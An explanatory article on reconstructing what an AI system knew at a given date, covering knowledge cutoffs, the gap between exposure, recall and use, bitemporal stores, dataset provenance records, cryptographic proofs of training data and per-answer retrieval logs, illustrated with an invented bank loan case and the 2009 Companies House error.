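# Tracing what an AI system knew and when: provenance records, audits and their limits

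## What it means to say that an AI system knew something at a given date

After an AI system has given advice or taken part in a decision, someone may need to establish what information it had then, where the information came from and when it arrived. A regulator may need this to investigate a complaint, or a court to decide a claim for damages. A researcher may want to know whether a model predicted an event or already had information about it. Most such systems run on a large language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The system also includes databases the model can search, instructions the operator writes, and software that passes text between these parts.

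In an invented case, the public companies register published a filing on 2 March 2026 that listed a firm as insolvent since 27 February. A bank's document store added the filing on 5 March, and on 10 March the bank's AI assistant recommended refusing the firm a loan. The filing turned out to be wrong, and the store recorded the correction on 15 March. In June, a regulator asked the bank what the assistant knew on 10 March.

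Asking the assistant in June would give the bank very little evidence of what it knew on 10 March. *AI Meets Brain* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of memory in brains and machines, describes language models as "natively stateless", meaning that each run is independent and nothing carries over to the next unless other software saves it. The assistant would answer from June's documents, in which the firm is solvent, and perhaps with a newer model. What would count as evidence about 10 March depends on where the information was stored and on what the regulator means by "knew".

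### Weights, external stores and context

According to Liang and colleagues, information can be in the model's weights, in a store outside the model, or in the text the model is processing.

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its output. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights step by step so that the model gives a higher probability to the word that comes next in the text. Through these adjustments, facts in the text influence the weights. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller and more specific body of material, such as a bank's customer-service transcripts. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can supply from its weights alone, without reading from a document.

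A model's weights stay fixed once training ends. The knowledge cutoff is the date at which the training data ends, normally before training finishes, and the weights lack later events. A single date can mislead because the training data often covers the last months before it thinly. Anthropic's *Models overview*, which lists the company's Claude models, gives both a "reliable knowledge cutoff", up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive, and a "training data cutoff". In April 2026 the two dates were the same for one of the three models in the table and five months apart for the other two. Researchers also estimate cutoffs from outside by asking a model questions tied to particular dates. A bank that fine-tunes a model can add newer facts to its weights, and the original developer's dates do not apply to those facts.

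An external store is a database, a document collection or an agent's saved notes. Retrieval is the step in which software searches the store for passages relevant to a request and passes them to the model. The bank can add a filing to its store in seconds without changing the model's weights.

The context is all the text that the model receives for one answer: the operator's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved material. Sometimes a fact appears only there. In August 2026 the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog part of the standing instructions for the model Claude Opus 5. According to these instructions, Anthropic suspended access to two other models in June 2026 because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July. The instructions add that these events came after the end of the model's training data, "so Claude knows about them only from this notice".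 A search of the weights or the training text would find no trace of them. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that updates to these instructions do not apply to developers who call the models directly through its programming interface. On the same day, a model with the same weights can therefore have a fact available in the consumer app but not in a bank's software.

If the training data in the loan case ended before March 2026, the weights cannot contain the filing. The store held the filing from 5 March. It was in the context on 10 March only if the system retrieved it that day, and only a record of that day's retrieval can show whether it did.

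An outsider can inspect some of these places far more easily than others. An auditor can open a database row, read the firm's name and the word "insolvent", and see the source document and the time of entry, provided that the designers kept those fields. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents (2025)*, a survey, describes such memory as made of "visible and editable discrete units". A weight, by contrast, is a number with no subject, source or date attached. It helps produce text on many topics, and training spreads what the model learns across many weights. The original wording may not survive either. *How do language models learn facts? (2025)* defines a model's knowledge as information abstracted from the form in which the model met it, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France, as distinct from any particular sentence saying so. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026)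 rates external stores as the strongest kind of memory for provenance and deletion logs, and memory inside the model as the weakest for audit and deletion.

Researchers have located and altered individual facts in models' weights, so the weights are not wholly opaque, but it is harder to determine what a model met in training. In *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, Suslov (2026) fine-tuned a model of about 600 million parameters on 155,844 questions and answers about invented people, leaving other invented people out of the data. He then trained a second network to tell, from the model's internal activity, whether a question concerned people the model had been shown, people it had not, or a mixture. The network was right in 67 to 69 per cent of cases overall, but in only about half of the mixed ones. Giving it the weights themselves, in 291,121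 chunks, did not improve its overall score on this task. The study tested one small model and one design for the second network, and a better design may exist. However, the conditions were favourable, because Suslov had a complete list of what the fine-tuning contained.

### Exposed, able to answer, used

"The assistant knew about the insolvency" can mean three things. It can mean that the model was exposed to the fact, either in its training data or in its context. It can mean that the model was able to produce the fact in reply to a question. Or it can mean that the model used the fact, so that the fact affected the answer at issue. If the insolvency filing was in the bank's document store on 10 March but the retrieval system did not return it, the bank held the information but the model was never exposed to it.

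Exposure does not guarantee an ability to answer. The best measurements of the gap come from Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, who tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, a source that developers very probably train on. For each question *q* they collected eight answers and computed the share that was correct,

g(q) = c / (c + i),

where *c* and *i* count the correct and incorrect answers. They call a fact encoded if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on at least one of two prompts that reproduce the Wikipedia text leading up to it. They call it known only if g(q) exceeds 0.5 on all four of a set of ordinary questions, two of which run in the reverse direction (from the club to the band that first played there, say, as well as from the band to the club).

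GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, then among the strongest models, encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Yet models of this class failed to recall 26 to 34 per cent when they had to answer at once, and 11 to 12 per cent even when they could reason first. Recall was worst for rare facts. Between the most and least visited Wikipedia pages, Gemini 3 Pro's encoding rate fell only from 99.5 to 94.5 per cent, while its direct recall of the encoded facts fell from 84.6 to 63.3 per cent. Models could also often pick the right answer to a reverse question from a list when they could not produce it unaided. An investigator therefore learns little about a model's training data when it fails to answer a question about an obscure firm, because it might produce the fact if given a different wording, a multiple-choice list or more time to reason.

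A right answer also does not prove that a model was exposed to the fact. When Calderon and colleagues let models reason, the models recovered a small share of the facts that had shown no sign of being in the weights. The test for encoding may have missed some of these facts, and the models may have inferred or guessed others. In the loan case, a model could infer trouble from late accounts and a departing finance director without having seen any filing.

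Use is the hardest of the three to show. A model may have a fact in its context and give an answer that does not depend on it. Liang and colleagues note that models tend to miss material in the middle of a long context. A model can also state a fact correctly but fail to act on it. The blog article *Your Agent's Memory Needs Two Clocks* cites results from STALE, a benchmark that tests whether a model detects that new information has made an old note obsolete. For instance, if a user mentions a leg injury, the note that the user cycles to work no longer holds. One model identified the change in 76 per cent of cases when asked directly, but adapted its behaviour in only 39 per cent.

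A log that places the filing in the assistant's context on 10 March would show that the assistant was exposed to it, but not that the assistant used it, because the recommendation might have rested entirely on the firm's weak cash flow. Testing for use requires varying the evidence, for example by running the same request without the filing and comparing the results.

### When a fact was true, when it was published and when the system held it

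The regulator's question also runs together dates that are easy to confuse.

| Date in 2026 | Event in the loan case | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | Insolvency begins, according to the filing | Start of the fact's valid time, as claimed |
| 2 March | The register publishes the filing | Publication |
| 5 March | The bank's store takes in the filing | Start of its recorded time |
| 10 March | The assistant recommends refusal | Possible use |
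| 15 March | The store records the correction | End of its recorded time |

Database researchers settled the vocabulary in the 1990s. *The Consensus Glossary of Temporal Database Concepts* (Jensen, Dyreson and colleagues, 1998) defines the valid time of a fact as the time when it "is true in the modeled reality". Its "transaction time", or recorded time, is the time during which the fact is current in the database and can be retrieved. Users usually supply valid times, which can be mistaken and can lie in the future. The database generates recorded times, which cannot extend into the future and which nobody may change afterwards. Recent work on the memory of AI agents calls recorded time "ingestion time" in *Time and Space (2026)*, "recording time" in *LEDGER (2026)* and "belief time" in *post-graph-rag (2026)*.

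The phrase "modeled reality" matters here because the firm in the loan case was never insolvent. The valid time starts on 27 February only in the filing's account of the world. The recorded time, 5 to 15 March, is a fact about the bank's store and remains true even though the filing was wrong. A query about the firm's position on 10 March would have returned "insolvent" if run that day, and would return "solvent" if run in June. Both answers match the record at the time of the query.

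With only one date per entry, the bank could not tell a change in the world from a correction to the record. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control (2026)* makes the same point about audits of AI agents. If an entry changed from "insolvent" to "solvent" on 15 March, the firm would appear to have recovered, and the bank would seem to have refused a loan to an insolvent firm. In fact, the firm was healthy, and the bank refused the loan because of a false filing. *LEDGER* distinguishes the two times in its definitions but treats them as the same in its own system.

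A document can be public before an AI system has access to it. Between 2 and 5 March, anyone could read the filing, but it was not in the bank's store. If the assistant had made its recommendation on 4 March, the regulator could fairly have asked whether the bank should have updated its store faster. The answer would help the regulator judge the bank's diligence but would not change what information the assistant had.

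These dates differed in a dispute over a British register that involved no AI, described by Mr Justice Edis (2015) in *Sebry v Companies House*. On 28 January 2009 the High Court ordered the winding up of Taylor & Son Limited, a company in Manchester. Companies House, the agency that keeps the register, received the order on 12 February. On 20 February an examiner entered it against Taylor & Sons Limited, an unrelated engineering firm in South Wales. The agency sent the false information to its bulk-data subscribers, including credit-reference companies, on 21 February, and staff removed the entry from the register on 23 February. One of the three data feeds carried a correction on 10 March. The other two had no way to alter information, so the error remained there until notice arrived that Taylor & Sons had gone into administration, which happened on 9 April.

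On 5 March 2009, the register was correct but copies of it were wrong. Recorded time is specific to each store, so a lender that relied on one of the feeds would need that feed's history to show what data it had. Deleting the entry also removed the explanation for it. One subscriber, finding a liquidation in its own data and none on the website, wrote to ask "when and why you removed this information", and waited twelve days for an answer. Edis held that Companies House had owed the firm a duty of care and that the error had caused the administration. A year later another judge allowed an appeal to go ahead, according to the BBC's *Appeal in £8.8m Companies House spelling mistake case* (2016).

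### Provenance, traceability and audit

Provenance is the recorded origin and history of a piece of data, a model or an output. The standard definition, in W3C's *PROV-DM*, covers the entities, activities and people involved in producing the thing. The filing's provenance would include who submitted it, when the register published it and which program copied it into the bank's store. Traceability is the ability to follow an answer or decision back to the data, model version and inputs behind it. It requires both records and links between them. Even a perfect history of the filing would not help trace the recommendation of 10 March if nothing connected the two.

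In an audit, someone examines a system or its records and must be able to check the result without taking the operator's word. Auditors of company accounts have long worked this way. Azarang (2026), in *From Traceability to Justifiability*, points out that their standards rank asking people as weak evidence, to be combined with inspecting the records or repeating the procedure. The standards also treat undocumented work as not done. By these standards, an assurance from the bank that its assistant "would have seen" the filing is weak evidence.

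*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes a scenario that shows what an auditor would want to know. A bank fine-tunes a third-party model to answer mortgage questions and connects it to its product catalogues. Months later, a customer complains that the advice they followed was unsuitable. The investigators must find out which version of the model was serving that customer, which instructions and settings were active, who had approved them, and whether anyone had made an emergency change. In many organisations, according to the paper, these details are scattered across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads. In the loan case, investigators would also need the retrieved documents as they stood on the day, because a log entry showing that the assistant read document 4821 is of little use if someone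 has since rewritten it.

Records must also be kept long enough to be available if the decision is later challenged. The judgment on the 2009 error came almost six years after the error. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration agreed in *AI System Documentation* (2024) that documentation should be kept for some years after a system goes out of use. One commenter proposed three years and another at least seven. Legal duties to keep such records vary by country and type of system.

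With all of this, the bank could reconstruct the decision by reassembling the same model, instructions and documents to show what the assistant had before it on 10 March. To explain the decision, the bank would also have to identify which of those things made the difference, which even a complete reconstruction may not show. Whether the recommendation was justified is a separate question, which Azarang ties to the evidence available at the time. By that test, the correction of 15 March has no bearing on the assistant's recommendation, though it does affect what the bank owed the firm from that date.

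## Records of what went into a model

In the loan case, the filing could have reached the assistant through its weights as well as through the document store. Suppose the bank had fine-tuned its model in early March on a collection of recent filings. To find out whether the false filing was among them, the regulator would need to know which text the bank collected and when, what it removed, and which version of the result it trained on. Every pretrained model has a similar but much longer history.

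### From source text to released model

A model's history begins when a developer copies text from websites, archives or its own files. A good record gives the source, the date of copying and the licence, which is the owner's terms for using the text. The developer then filters out duplicates, spam and other unwanted material. The result is a dataset version, and any later addition or removal makes a new version. A training run processes one or more versions in a particular order and saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment. Fine-tuning continues training from a checkpoint with other data. Finally, the developer picks a checkpoint and releases it to users.

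Tracing the filing requires records of every step. Even a complete list of the collected text does not show whether filtering removed the filing, and a complete dataset record does not show which checkpoint was running on 10 March.

PROV, a standard from the web's standards body, supplies a vocabulary for such records. In W3C's *PROV Model Primer* (2013), an entity is a thing, such as a file or one version of it. An activity is a process that uses entities and generates new ones, and an agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for an activity. The bank's record might look like this:

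| Activity | Date in 2026 | Entities used | Entity generated | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection | 3 March | Filings on the public register | Raw snapshot | Data team |
| Filtering | 4 March | Raw snapshot, filtering script | Dataset version 1 | Data team |
| Fine-tuning | 6 March | Dataset version 1, base model | Checkpoint 3 | Machine-learning team |
| Release | 9 March | Checkpoint 3 | Assistant model 2.1 | Release manager |

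PROV stores each link as a short statement, such as `used(fine-tuning, dataset-v1, -)` or `wasGeneratedBy(checkpoint-3, fine-tuning, -)`, where the dash marks an optional detail left blank. The regulator follows the links back from model 2.1 to a snapshot taken the day after the register published the filing. PROV treats each revision of a document as a new entity, so if the bank deleted the false filing on 16 March, it would create dataset version 2, but model 2.1 would still derive from version 1.

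In PROV, one thing is derived from another if its existence or content is at least partly due to that other thing, so a model is derived from every document in its training data. A derivation record can show that a model was exposed to a fact, but not that the model could produce the fact or used it in an answer.

*Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) reviews several standard forms that developers and researchers have proposed for this information. A datasheet describes a dataset's contents, collection method, intended uses and licence. A model card covers a model's performance and limitations. A software bill of materials lists every component of a program with its origin and licence. Two standards for such lists, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI. *SetGo* (2026) describes a tool that writes dataset records in a PROV-compatible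 form and attaches a checksum to each data file.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

Anyone with access to such records could alter them after a complaint. Cryptographic hashes make the changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, called its hash or digest. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 256 bits. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that share one. If the regulator received the hash of dataset version 1 in March, it could check in June that the bank was handing over the same file.

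A manifest is a list of files with their hashes. A developer signs the manifest by computing a value with a secret key, and anyone can check that value with the matching public key. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) shows how an author can publish a manifest in place of texts they may not redistribute. Its release contains the sources' addresses, version identifiers and SHA-256 hashes, and a script that fetches the texts. When the author fetched the sources again on 31 July 2026, fifteen of the seventeen matched their hashes. The manifest describes the provenance of the other two as "documentary rather than cryptographic".

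A developer can sign a new file with an old date, so a signature alone does not prove a file's date. To obtain a trusted timestamp, the developer sends the file's hash to an outside service, which signs it together with the current time. The timestamp shows that the file existed by then, though the file may be older and its contents may be false.

A public log can provide similar evidence. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a specification from the internet standards body IETF, describes append-only logs for the certificates that identify websites. Someone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for an entry can later demand proof that the log contains that entry. If the operator cannot supply it, that is evidence that the log is not working correctly. A model developer could log the hashes of its datasets in the same way.

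Such logs rest on Merkle trees, which also allow a developer to prove that one document belongs to a large dataset without handing over the rest. Take a dataset of eight documents. The developer hashes each one to obtain h1 to h8 and then hashes these in pairs, so that h12 = H(h1, h2), and so on. The four results combine into h1234 and h5678, and these into a single hash, the root, which the developer publishes. To show later that document 3 was in the dataset, the developer supplies the document and three hashes: h4, h12 and h5678. The auditor computes

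h3 = H(document 3)
h34 = H(h3, h4)
h1234 = H(h12, h34)
root = H(h1234, h5678)

and compares the result with the published root. A different document would give a different root. Each doubling of the dataset adds only one hash to the proof. Since 2³⁰ is 1,073,741,824, a proof for one document among about a billion needs 30 hashes, or 960 bytes.

*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) builds a training ledger on this structure. The developer computes a Merkle root over the identifiers of all training documents. After each training step, or at chosen checkpoints, the developer records which documents the step used and a fingerprint of the resulting weights. An auditor recomputes the root, follows the chain of entries, compares the first and last fingerprints with the claimed models, and looks for inconsistent evaluation results. These checks would expose a later edit to the ledger, but not false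 document identifiers entered from the start, because they don't repeat any of the training.

### Showing that a document was absent

The bank might instead want to prove that the filing was not in its training data. If it sorts the document hashes before building the tree, it can show two neighbouring entries that the filing's hash would have to fall between. For a billion documents, this takes at most about 60 hashes. But the proof covers only one exact file. A copy with a different header has a different hash, and the proof can't show whether the bank used text that it left off the list.

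Showing that a document is absent from a training dataset takes work, even when the dataset is complete and public. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) required documents that were not in the training data of OLMo 2, a language model whose training data is published. The study searched all 13 components of that data, 8.3 tebibytes in total, for verbatim overlaps of at least 40 words, and discarded 156 candidate documents. The paper acknowledges that shorter or heavily paraphrased overlaps may remain. A sentence reporting that a firm is insolvent has far fewer than 40 words, so this search could miss it.

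For a closed dataset, the auditor must also establish that the list is complete. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) gives the example of a developer who could train first on a private collection of web text and then on the declared dataset. The list would be incomplete even though every document on it was genuine. To rule this out, the auditor needs evidence that the declared data, and nothing else, produced the weights.

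### Proving that a dataset produced a model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, named this task "proof of training data". An auditor could in principle repeat the whole training run and compare the weights, but a government that checked every developer this way would need as much computing power as all of them together. Small hardware effects also prevent two ordinary runs from ending in exactly the same weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) addresses the hardware problem but not the amount of computing needed. In one small test, training took 11 seconds and the audit took 13.5.

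Choi and colleagues look for cheaper checks. The developer gives the auditor the training data in order, the code and the saved checkpoints. One check uses the fact that a model fits text it has just trained on unusually well. For a document *d* and a checkpoint *W*, the auditor computes

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out documents − loss on d,

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts the text. In honest runs, M was on average highest at the checkpoint saved just after training on *d*, so checkpoints that a developer has made up stand out. The auditor also repeats a few stretches of training. In addition, the developer must derive the random order of the documents from a hash of the dataset. Changing one bit of one document would give an entirely different order, which makes it very hard to invent a false dataset that leads to the same weights.

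The method is weak at detecting small undeclared additions. An auditor cannot compute M for a document that nobody has disclosed, and can practically repeat only a few stretches of training. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches, and that it cannot yet detect copyright violations. A single company filing would be even harder to detect. The method also excludes reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts, because the data does not exist in advance.

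*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that records every update to the weights instead of occasional checkpoints. For each update, the software stores a hash of the data and a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after. It then repeats a random sample of the updates, 1 per cent in the main tests. In those tests it caught nearly all the tampering at the levels that other researchers have found sufficient to corrupt a model. If each update is independently repeated with probability *p*, the probability that *k* false updates all escape detection is (1 − p)ᵏ. With *p* at 0.01, 500 false updates all escape less than 1 per cent of the time, but a single false update escapes 99 per cent of the time. The resulting certificate is therefore good evidence about whether a model was trained on a large body of undeclared text, but poor evidence about a single document.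 The practical version also relies on a deliberately obscured program on the developer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot forge or modify this program.

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to convince an auditor that it carried out a specified computation correctly, without revealing the private data or relying on sampling. The developer first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that fixes the data and weights. It then expresses the training step as a large set of equations and answers random challenges, which it would almost certainly fail if the result were false.

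Proofs are quick to check but slow to produce, and the proving time depends heavily on the design. For networks of about 10 million parameters, *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update, while Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds, according to the comparison in *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The largest models appear in *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which proves steps of low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the proving time at about a thousand times that of the step itself. At the rate for the slowest 13-billion-parameter model, proving 1,000 steps, each on one example, would take 69 hours, not counting the commitments.

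| Work | What the auditor can check | Largest model tested | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether the declared data broadly matches the checkpoints | 1 billion parameters | 1.3% of training compute, plus repeated stretches |
| Liu and Sharma | Which data went into each update, with random repeats | 2 billion | Up to 19% more training time |
| *zkDL* | Whether each update was correct | 10 million | Under 1 second per update |
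| Liao and colleagues | Whether each fine-tuning step was correct | 13 billion | 122 to 249 seconds per step |
| Liang and colleagues (*zkLLMPoT*) | How a fixed checkpoint scores on the auditor's texts | 13 billion | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

Neither of the two entries at 13 billion parameters proves what data the model was pretrained on. Liao and colleagues start from a finished base model, so their proof gives no information about what that model learned in pretraining. *zkLLMPoT* proves only a checkpoint's score on test texts, which the auditor chooses after the developer commits to the checkpoint. Despite the phrase "proof of training" in its full title, it does not prove which data produced the weights. The largest pretraining run in the table has 2 billion parameters, and its evidence comes from sampling.

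Proofs of training also need ordinary records. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), provenance records can establish which datasets were eligible for use, and proofs can establish which batches the developer actually used. Neither shows that a file labelled "register filings, March 2026" contains those filings. *ZKPROV* (2025) partly fills this gap with a proof that a designated authority authenticated the dataset, but the assurance still depends on how carefully the authority checked it.

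### What audits of real datasets found

All these methods start from a record of the data, and audits of publicly shared datasets have found the records poor. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, an early audit by Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), legal and machine-learning experts traced 1,858 fine-tuning datasets in 44 popular collections. On three sites that list datasets, including GitHub and Hugging Face, 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets had no stated licence. The auditors reduced the share to 30 per cent by searching papers and repositories, so much of the missing information existed elsewhere. Between 16 and 29 per cent of the sites' entries gave a licence more permissive than the correct one, often because contributors had listed the licence for a project's code instead of the one for its data.

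Original sources were also often lost or little known after several rounds of repackaging, and volunteers had to go through about 500 academic papers to find them. Licensing practice was already improving, however. Only 12 per cent of the datasets released in 2023 had no licence, compared with roughly 50 to 80 per cent in most years before 2022.

Later audits traced datasets into models and software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) linked Hugging Face datasets and models to nearly 140,000 software repositories. Jewitt and colleagues did a similar audit on data from August 2025 and checked whether the files supported the licence labels. Of those labelled with one of three common permissive licences, 96.5 per cent of datasets and 95.8 per cent of models lacked the licence text. Only 27.6 per cent of models trained on datasets with complete licence files kept the dataset's copyright notice.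 These figures do not show that records have deteriorated since 2023, because requiring the licence text is a stricter test than requiring a label.

To build their sample, Jewitt and colleagues began with 152,246 Hugging Face models, comprising those with at least one "like" from a user and the models from which these descended. They could link only 39,942 of them, about 26 per cent, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they counted links through an ancestor. Of the 12,514 dataset names mentioned on model pages, they could not match 2,321 to any dataset. An investigator relying on the declared metadata therefore could not trace about three-quarters of these models to any identifiable training dataset.

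All three audits cover material that people chose to share. They do not assess the internal records of companies that keep their training data private, although some laws now require such companies to publish summaries.

### Errors that complete records can leave

Whoever uploads a model to Hugging Face supplies the dataset names on its page, and PROV statements are likewise assertions by the people who write them. A hash or signature can show that a record has not been altered, but not that it was correct to begin with. If the bank's data team had entered the collection date as 1 March by mistake, the signed record would wrongly rule out the possibility that the data included the filing of 2 March.

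Dates on web text are especially unreliable. Mahari and colleagues used a dataset's publication date as the latest possible date for its text, which may be years older. The date printed on a web page, by contrast, can be earlier than some of the page's text. If a news site published an article about the firm on 20 February and added the insolvency on 3 March, the page might still show the February date. A developer who kept only pages dated before March would then include the insolvency. The date on which the developer copied the page is safer, because the copy cannot contain anything added later.

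The same claim can also enter a dataset through many documents. In the 2009 Companies House case, commercial data feeds copied the false entry, and some kept it after the register had removed it. A developer who deletes the original filing from a dataset may leave a credit report, a news item and a forum post that repeat it, each with its own hash and source. A proof that the filing was absent would be correct, but it would be weak evidence that the model was not trained on the claim.

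Synthetic data, meaning text written by a model, can completely hide where information came from. Mahari and colleagues found that 45.5 per cent of datasets limited to non-commercial or academic use were synthetic, compared with 13 to 14 per cent of the others. Suppose the bank took customer questions from January and had a newer model write answers to them in April. The dataset might have January dates even though the answers contained facts from March. A PROV record could identify the model that wrote them, but an auditor could not trace the facts any further if that model's developer had not published its training data.

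Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, creates the same gap on a larger scale. A proof of training could confirm every document and update, but the documents where the facts first appeared would be in the other model's training data. If the developer does not disclose the other model, an investigator has to use statistical tests to look for signs of it in the finished model.

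## Records of what a deployed system stored and retrieved

If the filing reached the assistant through the bank's document store, even complete training records would not help the regulator, who would need a history of the store's contents and a log of what the software passed to the model on 10 March.

### Storing facts with two dates

A bitemporal store gives every fact two periods, its valid time and its recorded time, and keeps old rows when a fact changes. Suppose the bank's store had listed the firm as solvent since 12 January, based on its annual accounts. When the filing arrived on 5 March, the software ended the recorded time of that row. It then added two rows based on the filing, one showing the firm as solvent until 27 February and the other showing it as insolvent from that day. On 15 March the software ended the recorded time of both rows and added a row for the correction.

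| Row | Status | Valid from | Valid until | Recorded from | Recorded until | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Solvent | 12 January | open | 12 January | 5 March | Annual accounts |
| 2 | Solvent | 12 January | 27 February | 5 March | 15 March | Accounts and filing |
| 3 | Insolvent | 27 February | open | 5 March | 15 March | Filing |
| 4 | Solvent | 12 January | open | 15 March | open | Correction |

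Each period includes its start date and excludes its end date. A query needs two dates: *v*, the day the question is about, and *r*, the day whose records should supply the answer. It returns the row for which

valid from ≤ v < valid until, and recorded from ≤ r < recorded until.

The regulator sets both dates to 10 March to find out what the store held that day about the firm's position on that date. Only row 3 meets both conditions, so the answer is "insolvent". The regulator then keeps *v* at 10 March and sets *r* to 1 June to find out what the store held on 1 June about the firm's position on 10 March. Only row 4 meets both conditions, so the answer is "solvent". With both dates at 4 March, the query returns row 1, which confirms that the filing had not yet reached the store.

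Many systems keep one row per fact and overwrite it. On 15 March such a system would replace "insolvent" with "solvent", and in June nobody could recover the earlier entry from the table. The regulator might then conclude that the assistant had recommended refusal against the evidence in the bank's own store.

*LEDGER* compares its own memory software, which keeps old values, with Mem0, a widely used memory layer in which a language model decides whether to add, update or delete each fact. Mem0's updates overwrite the old text. Of 93 questions about earlier dates in simulated coding projects, LEDGER answered 69 correctly and Mem0 answered 27. In another 27 answers, Mem0 gave a value from a later date than the one asked about. LEDGER's designers wrote the simulated projects themselves, and the two systems also differ in how they extract and search for facts, so overwriting may not explain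 the whole gap.

The bank would not need special AI software to keep both periods. The 2011 edition of SQL, the standard database language, defines tables for valid time and for recorded time, according to a University of Arizona page on temporal databases. However, Niksarli and Baheti (2026) observe in *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* that most applications make little use of these features.

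### Rebuilding a past state from a journal

A system can also store every change and work out past states when someone needs them. *Event Sourcing*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's website, describes systems that record every change to the data as an event in a log. A program can discard the current data, start with an empty store and rerun the events up to any moment. The bank's log would contain the accounts on 12 January, the filing on 5 March and the correction on 15 March. Rerunning the events up to 10 March would rebuild the store as it stood that day.

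Such a journal is append-only, so software can add entries but not change earlier ones. Chained hashes can expose later edits. *How do you reconstruct what an agent knew when it decided?*, a guide from Akka, which sells this kind of software, contrasts journals with ordinary application logs. Engineers choose what goes into an application log, and monitoring tools often keep only a sample of requests to save money, so a decision that a customer later disputes may be missing.

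Akka describes the reconstruction as exact, but it is exact only if every change passes through the journal. If an administrator edits the bank's database directly, a replay will produce a state that the assistant never had. Replay can also go wrong when a language model turns incoming documents into facts, because the model may extract different facts the second time. The journal therefore has to include the extracted facts as well as the documents. LEDGER saves every model response under a hash of the model, prompt and output format, so a repeat run reads the saved responses instead of calling the model again.

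Deletion limits what a replay can recover. When a user asks LEDGER to forget a fact, the software erases all the fact's past values and keeps only a marker that a deletion took place, so a later query about the fact on an earlier date gets no answer. Niksarli and Baheti's store instead ends both periods of a deleted fact and keeps the text permanently, which serves an auditor better but may conflict with a duty to erase. Text deleted from LEDGER can also survive in earlier snapshots, saved model responses and run logs, because the deletion does not reach them.

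### What to save for each answer

The history of the store would show the regulator what the assistant could have found on 10 March. To show what it did find, the software has to save a record at the time. *Temporal Patterns* (2005), an earlier article on Fowler's site, gives similar advice for billing systems. To explain an old bill, a company could keep a full bitemporal database, but the article argues that it is often better to save a detailed trace of the calculation when producing the bill. For an AI system's answer, the trace would need these items:

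| Item | Example from the loan case | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact release running on 10 March | Another release may answer differently |
| Instructions | The bank's full standing instructions that day | They may contain facts or lending rules |
| Query | The loan officer's request and the search terms the software made from it | The search terms affect which documents come back |
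| Index version | The build of the search index then in use | A rebuilt index may return other passages |
| Passages fetched | Twenty passages, with their ranks and document versions | They show what the search found |
| Passages placed in the context | The six that fitted, word for word and in order | They show what the model was exposed to |
| Tool results | The reply from a credit-score service | The service may reply differently later |
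| Sampling settings | Temperature and random seed | They control how much chance affects the wording |
| Output | The recommendation as the loan officer saw it | A rerun may not reproduce it |

The log needs separate entries for fetched passages and passages in the context because software often discards much of what it fetches. Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight is 20/20*, describe a memory system that runs up to four searches at once: by meaning, by keyword, through links between memories and by date. It merges the results by giving each passage the score

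score = sum of 1 / (60 + rank),

added up over the searches that returned the passage. If the keyword search ranked the insolvency filing first and no other search found it, the filing would score 1/61, or about 0.016. A report that two searches each ranked twentieth would score 2/80, or 0.025, and finish above it. Another model then rescores the merged list, and the software adds passages in order until it reaches a length limit. The filing could therefore appear in the search results without ever reaching the assistant.

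An investigator who reads only a system's answers can also miss information the model received. In one of LEDGER's tests, users asked the system to forget a fact by describing it, without identifying the original message. A comparison system that sends the whole conversation history with every question passed deleted values to the model in 46 test questions, but the model repeated them in only 4 answers.

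A history of the store is necessary even when a trace is saved. If the search had missed the filing on 10 March, the trace would not include it, and only the store's history could show that the bank had the filing at the time.

### How agent memory systems record time and source

An AI agent's memory is harder to trace than a document store, because software usually rewrites what the agent receives before saving it. Zep, a commercial memory service described by Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues in *Zep* (2025), keeps both the original and the rewritten form. It first saves each message or document whole, as an "episode", and a language model then extracts facts from it. Each fact has four timestamps: when it became true, when it stopped being true, when the system created it and when the system invalidated it. Facts and episodes link to each other, so an auditor could trace "the firm is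 insolvent" back to the filing it came from, or find every fact the model drew from that filing.

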